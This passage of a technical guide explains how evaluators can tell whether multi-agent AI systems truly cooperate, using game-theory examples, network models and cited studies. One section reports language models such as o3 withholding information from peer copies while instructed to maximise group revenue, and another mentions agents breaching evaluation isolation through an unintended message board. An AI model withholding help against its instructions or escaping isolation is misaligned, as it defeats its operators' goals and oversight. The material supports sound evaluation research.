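| Approximate tit-for-tat | 69 | −14 | 63 |

The top-left four cells give R = 68, T = 109, P = 2 and S = −56. An agent gains 109 − 68 = 41 by defecting against a cooperator (greed) and 2 − (−56) = 58 by defecting against a defector (fear). Two cooperators together earn 136, while a defector and a cooperator together earn 53. Coins is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma between these policies, with a strong incentive to defect whichever policy the other agent uses.

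Defection is no longer the better choice when the partner plays approximate tit-for-tat (last column). A defector earns 32, which is 33 less than the 65 a cooperator earns. The environment and the defector's skill are the same as before, so the change comes from the partner's behavior and is a real finding about the partner's policy.

An evaluator who finds that defection doesn't increase an agent's reward should therefore repeat the measurement with a partner that always cooperates. If defection now increases the reward, the original partners were deterring it. If it still doesn't, the environment offers no gain from defecting, which is enough to explain why the agents don't defect.

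### More than two agents

A full payoff matrix for five agents that can each cooperate or defect has 32 cells. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, which plots an agent's earnings against the number of other agents that cooperate. One curve shows what the agent earns if it cooperates, and the other shows what it earns if it defects.

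The conditions for a social dilemma are much the same as with two players, and the curves show the motives for defecting. The defectors' curve lies above the cooperators' on the left, where few others cooperate, if the motive is fear, and on the right, where many do, if it is greed.

In a made-up example, five agents share a river and an orchard. No apples grow unless at least one agent cleans the river. One cleaner is enough for 30 apples and two are enough for 60, the most the orchard can produce. Cleaners have less time to pick, so each gets half as many apples as an agent that never cleans.

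| Other agents that clean | Apples if the agent cleans too | Apples if it only picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 |

This game is a social dilemma because each agent gets 12 apples if all clean and none if nobody does, but an agent does better by only picking when at least two others clean. Suppose the evaluator finds exactly two agents cleaning. Each cleaner gets 7.5 apples but would get only 6.7 if it stopped. The group collects the maximum of 60 apples, and the two cleaners appear to be making a sacrifice for the other three, but all five agents are doing what is best for themselves. So besides showing that the game is a dilemma, the evaluator has to check whether an agent would gain by defecting at the point on the diagram where the agents have ended up.

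Real environments of this kind are too complex for anyone to work out the curves on paper, so Hughes and colleagues measured the curves by training agents under rules that forced some of them into a role. In Harvest, an apple orchard, they made some agents cooperate by stopping them from picking where few apples were left. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by taking away their ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. The measured curves satisfied the conditions in both games.

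This is good evidence that the temptation to free-ride exists, but weaker evidence about what unconstrained agents would do. An ordinary agent would have to learn to free-ride, whereas one that can't clean does it perfectly from the start. Replications should also leave the group reward out of the plotted payoffs, because it would make cleaning look more profitable than it is.

### Two deviation tests with fixed actions

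Training cooperators and defectors takes a lot of compute. It takes less to make all agents follow a fixed rule and then change what one of them does. Pant and Yu include two such tests in Coopetition-Gym, the platform whose reward ablations the previous section described. In its environments, an agent's action is the share of its resources that it contributes.

In the static test, all agents contribute the same share throughout the episode, and the test covers shares from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points. At 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, the test also has one agent halve its contribution while the others keep theirs. This counts as exploitation if that agent gains and its partners lose.

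Pant and Yu ran the static test for each algorithm and got the same classifications every time. They point out that this was inevitable, because the test feeds fixed actions into the environment and never uses the trained policies. This half of their audit can therefore describe only environments, although they present the audit as a way to distinguish algorithms that earn similar returns through different strategies.

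The temporal test starts with all agents contributing 50 per cent. One agent then deviates: it defects throughout, defects early on, switches to defection at one of nine points in the second half, defects only in the last step, or gradually reduces its contribution over the last fifth of the episode. In 504 tests of an abrupt switch, the deviator never gained at its partners' expense. Gradual reductions did benefit the deviator in 6 of the 20 environments, but the largest gain was 0.41 per cent of the baseline return. Pant and Yu attribute these gains to penalties that apply only when behaviour changes enough.

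An environment can produce a result of zero out of 504 without any penalties, so this result alone does not establish strong protection against defectors. In the platform's team-production game, each agent contributes between 0 and 50 units. The group produces 25 × (total contribution)^0.7, and each agent gets an equal share of that, minus what it contributed.

Suppose four agents contribute 25 each, which is 50 per cent. Excluding the platform's loyalty bonus, each earns 132.0. An agent that drops to zero earns less, 128.4, because at this level each unit it contributes raises its quarter of the output by more than one unit.

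Selfish agents would therefore raise their contributions, up to about 34 units each, or 68 per cent. (Pant and Yu give the selfish equilibrium as about 3.5 units, but their formula and constants yield a group total of 137, or 34 each.) Agents are tempted to free-ride only above that level, so a test that starts at 50 per cent cannot detect that temptation. If all four contribute 40 and one cuts back to 20, its earnings rise from 178.2 to 178.7, while each of the others loses about 19.

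At 50 per cent in this game, neither a purely selfish agent nor one that would give up its own reward for the group has a reason to contribute less. Both keep contributing, so the evaluator can't tell from their behaviour which kind of agent is playing.

### Isn't it better if agents can't defect?

People who build such systems may object that they want environments that make defection impossible or pointless. In such an environment, there seems to be little reason to prefer agents that could do harm and choose not to. Good rules protect the group from every kind of agent, including those trained badly or with bad intentions.

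This is good design advice, but it changes what the evaluation has to establish. The claim is now that the rules work, so the evaluator should test them with the most resourceful defectors available. Pant and Yu's own environments, for example, blocked every abrupt switch but not every gradual one. The gains were tiny, but a learning agent follows its reward and can move towards a small gain with enough training.

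Rules also fail, or no longer apply when the agents move to another environment. The isolation in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, for instance, failed once agents began using the unintended message board. After such a failure, the outcome depends on the agents. If they have trained only where defection was impossible, they have had no feedback on it, and we can't infer from their good record how they will act.

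The operator can keep the protection in the working system and remove it in a test copy. Results on how well the rules hold should be reported separately from results on what the agents do without them.

### Does the agent know how?

Even when defecting would earn agents more reward, they may be incapable of it. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks fired at their rivals more. They explain that hitting a moving rival is difficult, whereas an agent can collect apples peacefully while mostly ignoring the rival. In Wolfpack, larger networks made agents *less* likely to defect, because there the difficult skill is hunting together. An evaluator who judged a Gathering agent more cooperative than another with a larger network would therefore be measuring how well the agents aim.

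Laboratory scientists handle this kind of problem with a positive control. Before they trust a test that found no trace of a substance, they run it on a sample known to contain the substance. The equivalent here is an agent that the evaluator trains to defect. It should have the same network, observations and amount of training as the agents under evaluation, and differ only in its goal. If it learns to defect and benefits from it, the difficulty of the task no longer explains why the other agents don't defect.

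Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments contain such a control, although they ran it for a different purpose. They trained 100 pairs of agents in Coins on their own rewards, using the same method that produced the cooperators. These agents learned to take coins of every colour and earned 109 against a cooperator, so the network was strong enough to learn to take the coins that the cooperators left alone.

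They did the same with a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, so their combined reward is highest if neither scores. Agents trained on the sum of the rewards gently hit the ball back and forth. Agents trained on their own rewards tried to score, and earned 13 against a cooperator, whereas another cooperator would have earned −1.

The choice of training partner can spoil a positive control. When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a beginner with an expert defector in Coins, the beginner learned much more slowly because the expert reached the coins first. An evaluator who stopped such a run early might wrongly conclude that the network can't learn to defect. Training the control against cooperative partners avoids this problem.

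A successful control shows that this kind of agent can learn to defect, but not that the agent under evaluation already knows how. The evaluator can test this by copying the agent, rewarding the copy for defecting, and counting the episodes it needs to defect competently. If it needs a few dozen when a new agent needs thousands, the original already had most of the skill. A language model may not need retraining, since the evaluator can tell it to maximise its own payoff, although the wording may change its behaviour in other ways too. An audit also trains exploiters, which try to get the highest payoff they can by taking advantage of the group.

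### Unable or unwilling?

The same question arises when agents fail to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight language models from 2025 in a setting where an agent loses nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model work side by side for 20 rounds. Each copy always has two tasks to complete, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other copies hold. A copy can request pieces, send pieces it holds, and submit finished tasks. It keeps the pieces it sends.

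The instructions tell every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. Withholding information brings no private gain, so this is not a social dilemma, and a copy that withholds it is not defecting in the usual sense. A simple script that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits at once completes about 204 tasks.

To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. If a program answers every request, the model only has to make requests and submit tasks, so a low score suggests that it lacks the skill. If the program makes all the requests, a low score should mean that the model isn't answering them. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total:

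| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both do badly when nothing is automated, but for different reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash does well once a program makes its requests, so it shares information when asked but is bad at requesting it. When a program supplies the answers instead, o3 makes requests and submits almost perfectly, but it does as badly as before when a program makes the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information although they understand the task.

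Other evidence supports this for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched the private notes that the models wrote before acting and found explicit talk of withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, but in none of those by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. They acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. But when they added a bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. A bonus doesn't teach a model how to send information, so o3 had probably been able to do it all along.

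The evidence that o3-mini defected is much weaker. In the ordinary game it answered about 95 per cent of requests, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained language of this kind. If it were merely unwilling to share, automating the requests should have made little difference, but its score fell by two thirds. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, since they go to every holder of every missing piece in every round.

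Another sign of overload is that, with requests automated, copies of o3-mini submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which they already had all the information, and copies of o3 only 43 per cent. With answers automated, both submitted every such task. An agent that fails to submit its own finished work is not refusing to help anyone, so the scores in the middle column reflect mistakes as well as unwillingness to help. A cleaner test would automate the requests but send only as many as the model makes in the ordinary game.

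An evaluator can use the same approach to test restraint. If a program carries out the exploitation as soon as the model chooses it, the model needs no skill beyond making the choice, so the evaluator will not mistake clumsiness for restraint.

### Actions that nobody tried

An agent capable of defecting may never discover that defection would increase its reward. In Gathering, agents choose among eight actions, and their rate of random exploration falls from 100 to 10 per cent during training. Suppose a defection that increases reward requires five particular actions in a row, none of which the agent currently prefers. At the lowest exploration rate, the agent takes each action with a probability of 0.1/8 = 0.0125, so the probability that the full sequence starts at any given step is about three in ten billion. At that probability, the expected number of occurrences in 40 million steps,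 the length of a training run in Gathering, is about 0.01.

At the start of training, when the agent moves entirely at random, the same sequence comes up about once every 33,000 steps, but the agent may still be too clumsy to benefit from it. Hughes and colleagues describe a related problem. Agents have to learn to defect by exploring, and those that begin as cooperators may give up if the extra reward does not cover what they lose while they are still bad at it. If a cooperator earns 10, an expert defector 12 and a beginner 7, each early attempt lowers the agent's estimate of what defecting is worth, and it may never practise enough to reach 12. Price-setting programs can likewise keep prices high because they never try a price cut that would be profitable.

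The agent's own value estimates won't reveal the problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich noticed that cooperative agents in Coins never take their partner's coins, so their estimates of what taking one is worth may be inaccurate. To improve these estimates, they added a second training stage in which the partner kept playing the finished cooperative policy while the learner mixed cooperative, defecting and random moves and updated its values from the results.

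An evaluator can adapt this into a test. The training logs show how often the agent tried defecting in situations where defection yields more reward. If it almost never did, the evaluator gives it experience of successful defections against a partner that does not retaliate, then lets it choose freely and keep learning. If the agent now defects, it had been cooperating because it did not know that defection yields more reward. If it has learned this and still returns to cooperating, even though no partner punishes defection, its training signal probably contains something the evaluator has missed, and the evaluator should check the reward code next.

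## Does the cooperation come from who is connected to whom?

The pattern of connections between agents can let cooperators prosper even among agents that care only about their own payoff and know how to gain by defecting. Many experiments place agents on a ring, a grid or a model of a social network, where each agent meets only a few neighbours. If cooperators mostly meet other cooperators, they can earn more than defectors who mostly meet each other, and any rule that copies successful agents will then spread cooperation. The same cooperators would earn less than defectors if every agent met every other agent.

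### How a cluster protects its members

The standard model is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that another player gains a larger benefit b, and a defector gives up nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose twelve agents sit in a ring and each plays with the two beside it. Six cooperators sit together, and so do six defectors. A cooperator inside its block receives 3 from each neighbour and gives up 1 for each, so it earns 4. A cooperator at the edge of the block earns only 1. A defector at the edge earns 3, and the other defectors earn nothing. On average, cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 1.

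If the agents then change seats at random, cooperators earn 0.73 on average and defectors 3.27, although no agent has changed its behaviour. The collective return is still 24 a round, so measuring it alone would not detect the move. But an agent that copies high earners would mostly copy cooperators before the move and defectors after it.

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that clusters of this kind can sustain cooperation on a square grid, even among players who have no memory and cannot retaliate. Most later research on networks is about when clusters protect cooperators enough for cooperation to last.

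### How many neighbours are too many?

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, found that selection favours cooperation when b/c is greater than k, where b is the payoff a neighbour gains from an act of cooperation, c is the payoff the cooperator loses, and k is the number of neighbours each agent has. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation on a ring, where k = 2, but not on a square lattice, where k = 4.

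The rule assumes that strategies are copied by death-birth updating. At each step, one agent, picked at random, gives up its place, and its neighbours compete to fill it with a copy of their own strategy. Each neighbour's chance is proportional to its fitness, which is a constant plus what it earns in the game.

In the ring, a place can switch between cooperator and defector only at the border between the two blocks. If the defector at the border leaves, the contenders for its place are a cooperator that earns 1 and a defector that earns 0. If the cooperator at the border leaves, the contenders are a cooperator that earns 4 and a defector that earns 3. In both cases the cooperator earns b − 2c = 1 more than the defector, so the cluster tends to grow.

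Clusters on a lattice break up into complicated shapes, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation. They calculated that a cooperator competing for an empty place has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the competing defector. The extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, and helping all k neighbours subtracts ck, so the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by b − ck. On the lattice this difference is 3 − 4 = −1, so the defector tends to win.

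"Favours" here means that a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, takes over the whole population with a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of agents. A single defector among cooperators must also take over with a probability below 1/N. Both probabilities would be exactly 1/N if payoffs made no difference. This is a weak standard, since in a population of 100, cooperation can meet it even if a lone cooperator dies out 98 times in 100.

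The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k and that selection is weak, meaning that the game makes only a small difference to an agent's fitness. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 500, with a million runs per setting, a ratio above k was necessary for cooperation but not always sufficient. Results for the larger population matched the rule better.

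### The copying rule matters as much as the network

Under birth-death updating, an agent first reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its copy then replaces a random neighbour. On the ring, the border can now move only when the edge cooperator or the edge defector reproduces. The cooperator earns 1 and the defector earns 3, a gap of 2c that stays the same however large b is. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection always favours defectors under this rule. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, confirmed this for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on networks where all agents have the same number of neighbours.

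Under a third rule, imitation, a randomly picked agent either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, again in proportion to fitness. The edge defector's own 3 now counts in favour of defection, and the ratio must exceed k + 2.

| Copying rule | Cooperation needs | Ring, b/c = 3 | Ring, b/c = 5 | Lattice, b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > k | favoured | favoured | favoured |
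| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | not favoured | favoured | not favoured |
| Birth-death | impossible | not favoured | not favoured | not favoured |

The ring with b/c = 3 therefore supports cooperation under one rule and undermines it under the other two, with the same agents, payoffs and links. The information agents use when copying also matters. In the simulations of *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, cooperation required a lower b/c ratio when agents consulted more neighbours and also considered their own payoff, but if they ignored their own payoff, consulting more than one neighbour made no further difference. An evaluator who reports that a network promotes cooperation has to report the copying rule too, because it is also a confound.

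Most learning agents don't copy their neighbours. A Q-learner adjusts its estimates from its own rewards, and in the donation game defecting raises its payoff by kc a round whatever its neighbours do. A learner with no memory, no shared reward and no shared policy therefore has no reason to cooperate on any network. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of the field, similarly reports that, among simpler rules, imitation fosters cooperation more than myopic best response, where each agent switches to whatever move would earn the most against its neighbours' current moves. Clustering becomes a plausible cause of cooperation when training replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones.

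### Hubs and the price of a link

In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that cooperation did far better on "scale-free" networks, where a few agents, the hubs, have very many links and most have few. For some years these networks seemed to be an unusually powerful source of cooperation.

The mechanism depends on adding up each agent's payoffs across all its links. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 1.5, and every other payoff is 0. A hub with 20 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 10 if it cooperates and 15 if it defects. An agent with two links can earn at most 3, so the hub's neighbours copy the hub whether it cooperates or defects. A defecting hub ends up surrounded by defectors and earns almost nothing, whereas a cooperating hub ends up earning 20. When two such hubs are linked, the defecting hub copies the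 cooperating one, and its neighbours follow.

If each agent's payoff is instead its average per link, the cooperating hub earns 1. A defector with two links, both to cooperators, earns 1.5 and now looks more successful than the hub. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved gradually from totals to averages in populations of 5,000 to 50,000 agents with four links on average. With totals, cooperators dominated at every temptation payoff between 1 and 2. With averages, they nearly died out once the temptation passed 1.2, much as they do on networks without hubs. Cooperators still held most of the hubs until the averaging was nearly complete, but they lost hubs to defectors more and more often and so could no longer spread cooperation from there.

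Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, kept total payoffs and charged every player a fee h for each link. The fee lowers all four payoffs equally, so the dilemma stays the same. It had no effect on a network where everyone had eight neighbours, but a large effect on a scale-free network with the same average number of neighbours, because hubs are charged the most. At a fee of 0.3, a third of the payoff for mutual cooperation, the scale-free network helped cooperation only when the temptation to defect was at most 1.4. That limit fell to 1.1 at a fee of 0.6, and the advantage disappeared at a fee of 1.

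With fees of about 2 or more, the scale-free network seemed to regain its advantage, but Masuda calls this advantage spurious because cooperation would decline after enough generations. About half the agents were cooperating after 5,000 generations, however large the temptation, but half had also been cooperators at the start. Agents with few links kept their initial strategies, in some cases for more than 300,000 generations.

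Total payoffs can still be the right measure, since a trader with many customers may really earn more than one with few. The evaluator needs to know whether the agents in the system of interest earn per link or in total, and what each link costs them. It also matters whether links are fixed. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma on dynamic networks*, found that cooperation evolves even with averaged payoffs if players can change their links as well as their strategies.

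### People on networks

Experiments with people offer a check on these models, because the experimenter controls the network but not the rule by which players choose.

Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared a grid with a network whose players had unequal numbers of links (*Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma*, 2012). David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues varied the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), the number of neighbours and whether partners stayed the same (*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, 2014). Grujić, Röhl and colleagues analysed an experiment that compared a fixed grid with one whose structure kept changing (*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, 2012). *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* describes a more recent comparison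 of fixed and changeable links.

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 625 people on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each; others on a network with unequal numbers of links | On both, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 400 people on square grids; 15 groups with fixed neighbours, 10 whose neighbours changed after each interaction | Players revised their choices in similar ways in both, and not in a way that promotes cooperation |
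| Rand and colleagues | Fixed networks with b/c above or below k; shuffled partners for comparison | Cooperation stayed high when b/c exceeded k, and decayed otherwise or when partners changed |
| *Scaffolding cooperation* | 15 rounds; fixed links, or links that players could change | From an average start of 69.5%, cooperation fell to 42.8% with fixed links and to 57.0% when players received random suggestions for changing them |

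The figures for Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment come from a reanalysis, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior in large-scale Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2016). Both groups in the experiment played on a network, so it is strong evidence that hubs don't help people cooperate, but it can't by itself show that a network is no better than full mixing. Grujić and colleagues' data are more direct evidence on that question.

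One explanation for the disagreement is that the earlier experiments set the benefit of cooperating too low relative to its cost. The review of reputations and cooperation lists this among the possible reasons why people fail to cooperate on networks where models predict that they should. If so, the earlier results agree with those of Rand and colleagues, who also saw cooperation decay when b/c did not exceed k. This explanation is hard to apply to the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, though. Their players faced a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a cooperator who meets a defector earns as much as a defector would. Cooperating therefore has a cost only against another cooperator, so the game has no single ratio b/c to compare with k.

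People also may not copy their most successful neighbour, although the models assume they do. Many participants are "moody" conditional cooperators, whose choices depend on how many neighbours cooperated and on what they themselves did in the previous round. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled such players alongside steady cooperators and defectors, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a fully mixed population. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move about on a partly empty grid. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating defecting neighbours.

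Such players are a second possible explanation for the effect that Rand and colleagues found. On a fixed network, people meet the same neighbours again, so they can reward and punish them. Shuffling removes this opportunity together with the clusters. Punishment also depends on the number of neighbours, k. A player who makes one choice for everybody can punish a defector only by withdrawing help from all the other neighbours too, which harms more bystanders as k grows. A result that obeys the b/c rule could therefore come from reciprocity, clustering or both.

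### One network for 900 learners

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) place 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each plays with four neighbours. All the agents share one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Each agent sees its own last move and those of its neighbours. Its reward is the average payoff from its four games, so extra links would not bring the kind of advantage that hubs had. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one agent defects, it gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D. Weng and Lee vary D between 0.1 and 0.4.

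Agents choose moves at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated value, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour it. Weng and Lee started training at different temperatures and lowered them over 95,000 steps. They then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a fixed temperature of 0.10. Because every group was tested at the same temperature, differences between groups come from what the network had learned.

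Cooperation was high when agents had explored little, and fell steadily with more exploration and with larger D. Grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents showed the same decline. As exploration increased, the network's estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were almost equal. Cooperation became much less sensitive to exploration when the agents were given both the current temperature and how far training had progressed. Weng and Lee conclude that one network can't adapt to the mixed signals from hundreds of agents whose neighbours are all changing at once.

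Chance alone explains some of the cooperation. An agent that values both moves equally cooperates half the time at any temperature. When Weng and Lee locate the point of collapse, they count the shared network as cooperating if it cooperates more than 55 per cent of the time, which is only slightly more often than indifferent agents would.

Weng and Lee write in their abstract that spatial structure supports cooperation and that random networks eliminate it, but their detailed results don't match this. They tested D = 0.25 on four kinds of network, each with an average of four links per agent. The cooperation curves almost coincide for the grid, a network divided into modules, and a random network where every agent had exactly four neighbours. The small-world network, which combines local links with some long-range ones, was the only one where cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

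Weng and Lee's explanation is that long-range links disrupt local coordination. That can't be the whole explanation, because a random network has even more long-range links and did as well as the grid. In the usual construction of a small-world network, agents also end up with different numbers of neighbours, and a policy that takes four neighbours' moves as input may perform badly with three or six. Testing a small-world network in which every agent has exactly four links would separate the two explanations.

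The b/c rule does not account for the results either. This game is a donation game with c = D and b = 1 + D, so D = 0.25 gives a ratio of 5, which is greater than each agent's number of neighbours, four. The ratio was the same at every level of exploration, but cooperation collapsed as exploration increased. The rule applies to strategies that spread by copying, and these agents share a single policy, so they have nothing to copy from each other.

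Sharing a policy seems to matter more for cooperation than the shape of the network connecting the agents. Weng and Lee also divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own Q-network, so that about nine in ten of an agent's neighbours belonged to other groups. Cooperation was so much lower that they had to set the threshold for collapse at 15 per cent instead of 55. This may be partly because each Q-network learned from a tenth as many agents. An evaluator who had seen results only for the shared Q-network on the grid could easily have credited the grid with cooperation that depended largely on sharing a policy.

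### Links that carry reward

A network can also determine whose success an agent learns from. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (2020), Chu, Chinchali and Katti train controllers such as traffic lights, and each controller's training signal includes the others' rewards, discounted more heavily the further they are in the network. This makes sense for traffic, because a badly timed light delays cars at the next junction, but in a test of cooperation it combines two confounds, shared rewards and network structure.

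Suppose each agent in the donation game adds a fraction α of each neighbour's payoff to its own. If it cooperates with k neighbours, it loses kc, and its neighbours together gain kb. Its reward therefore changes by k(αb − c), which is positive whenever α is above c/b. This threshold does not depend on k, so with b = 3 and c = 1, any α above one third makes cooperation the selfish choice on both the ring and the lattice. It is the same threshold as the earlier one for shared reward.

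Rewiring the network before removing the shared reward would give the wrong answer. If the evaluator changes who plays with whom but the program still shares rewards along the old links, agents are no longer rewarded for helping their partners. Retrained agents will defect, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that clusters had protected the cooperators. If the program shares rewards along the new links, cooperation will survive, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the agents have a robust disposition to cooperate. The solution is to remove the shared reward first, retrain the agents, and only then change the network.

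### Taking the network apart

Three changes to the network are useful, and they remove different things:

| Change | Existing clusters | Same partners every round | Number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewire once, keeping each agent's number of links | broken up | yes | unchanged |
| Draw new partners every round | broken up | no | unchanged |
| Let everyone play with everyone | dissolved | yes | all the others |

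To rewire a network, the evaluator picks two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. The evaluator skips any swap that would link an agent to itself or duplicate an existing link, and repeats the procedure until little of the old pattern remains. Each agent keeps the same number of links throughout, so a drop in cooperation after rewiring can't come from the loss of hubs.

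Rewiring once is a weak test, because new clusters can form. Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule also holds on random networks, so agents that copy their neighbours can rebuild cooperation in their new neighbourhoods when b/c exceeds k. Drawing new partners every round prevents this, but it also prevents retaliation. If cooperation survives a single rewiring but fails when partners keep changing, either clustering or reciprocity could explain it. The evaluator can help separate the two by keeping partners fixed and hiding their past moves from the agents, which rules out retaliation against particular moves without disturbing the clusters.

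Full mixing also changes the scale of the payoffs, because each agent plays eleven games a round instead of the two it plays in the ring of twelve. Averaging rewards over games keeps them comparable, as in a reward ablation.

In all three tests, the evaluator should measure more than the rate of cooperation, because frozen policies that always cooperate will keep doing so wherever they are placed, as the six cooperators did when they changed seats. It is more informative to measure whether defectors now earn more than cooperators. The agents should then resume learning or copying under the new conditions for long enough that a decline in cooperation could show. These tests use agents from the same training run, so cooperation with strangers trained elsewhere needs a separate test.

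### Deployed systems have networks too

A warehouse robot mostly meets the robots in nearby aisles, and a trading program deals with a limited set of counterparties. If agents are deployed on the same network as in the experiment, they keep the protection it gives, and an engineer might ask why anyone should test them without it.

The engineer is right if the claim is only about that one system, but the protection can depend on details that people change without thinking of them as safety features. With b/c = 3, agents that copy their neighbours on a ring, where k = 2, pass the death-birth test. If each agent gets one more neighbour, perhaps to speed up deliveries, k rises to 3 and the ratio no longer exceeds it. An upgrade that changes how successful policies spread through the fleet could have the same effect, even if all the links stay the same.

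Counting links can also mislead, because an agent may have twenty contacts and deal mostly with two. For networks in which every agent's links have the same total strength, *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces the number of neighbours with an "effective degree" that accounts for link strength. An operator who wants to know how much denser contacts can become before cooperation fails should therefore record how often agents interact, and repeat the test with the densest pattern of contacts the system might plausibly reach.

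Deployed agents may also choose their contacts, which can raise or lower cooperation. In the *Scaffolding cooperation* experiment, people who could change their links cooperated more than those who could not, so a test on a fixed network may understate how well such agents will do. But a defector can also look for new contacts. Among agents that always cooperate, it earns 3 per link each round, which comes to 6 with its two links in the ring and 60 if it finds twenty partners. If the deployed agents can make and drop links, the test should let them do so, and should include a defector that can do the same.

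## Did the test run long enough?

Agents with the opportunity, skill and a clear incentive to defect can still look cooperative if the test stops too early. Three lengths of time affect the result. The episode is the full set of rounds the agents will play, and they may or may not know how many there are. The observation period is the play that the evaluator watches and scores. The training run is the experience the agents had before the test. Any of the three can hide defection or make agents look less cooperative than they are.

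| Horizon | How it can hide defection | How it can do the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Agents that expect many more rounds hold back because they fear retaliation | Agents that know the last round is near defect, although they would cooperate in an open-ended relationship |
| Observation period | The evaluator stops before the agents defect, or before the damage shows | The evaluator sees what a defector gains at first but not what it loses later |
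| Training run | The agents haven't yet learned that defection pays | The agents have learned to grab but not yet what grabbing costs them |

In a paper, "ten rounds" may mean that the agents knew the game had ten rounds, or that the researcher stopped an open-ended game after ten. The same cooperation rate means different things in the two cases.

### One ton too many

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If every agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again a month later. If every agent takes 11, the stock shrinks:

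| Month | Stock at start (10 each) | Total catch per agent | Stock at start (11 each) | Total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 22 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 33 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 39 |
| 12 | 100 | 120 | 0 | 39 |

After three months, the over-harvesters' total is 10 per cent higher than the restrained group's. Both groups have perfect equality and a sustainability score of two, which is the average month in which agents receive reward. In month four, the over-harvesters try to take 55 tons but only 30 are left, so each gets 6 and the lake is empty. A four-month test would therefore rank the restrained group higher, though only by a ton per agent.

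Overfishing shows in the stock before it shows in the catches. The stock is already 10 tons short after the first month, and the shortfall then grows to 30 and 70. A smaller excess takes longer to collapse the lake. If one agent takes 11 tons and the other four take 10 each, the stock at the start of months two to six is 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the lake collapses in month six. Agents that catch whole tons can't overfish by less than one ton a month, so six months are enough to expose any group that overfishes steadily from the start, but not a group that starts later.

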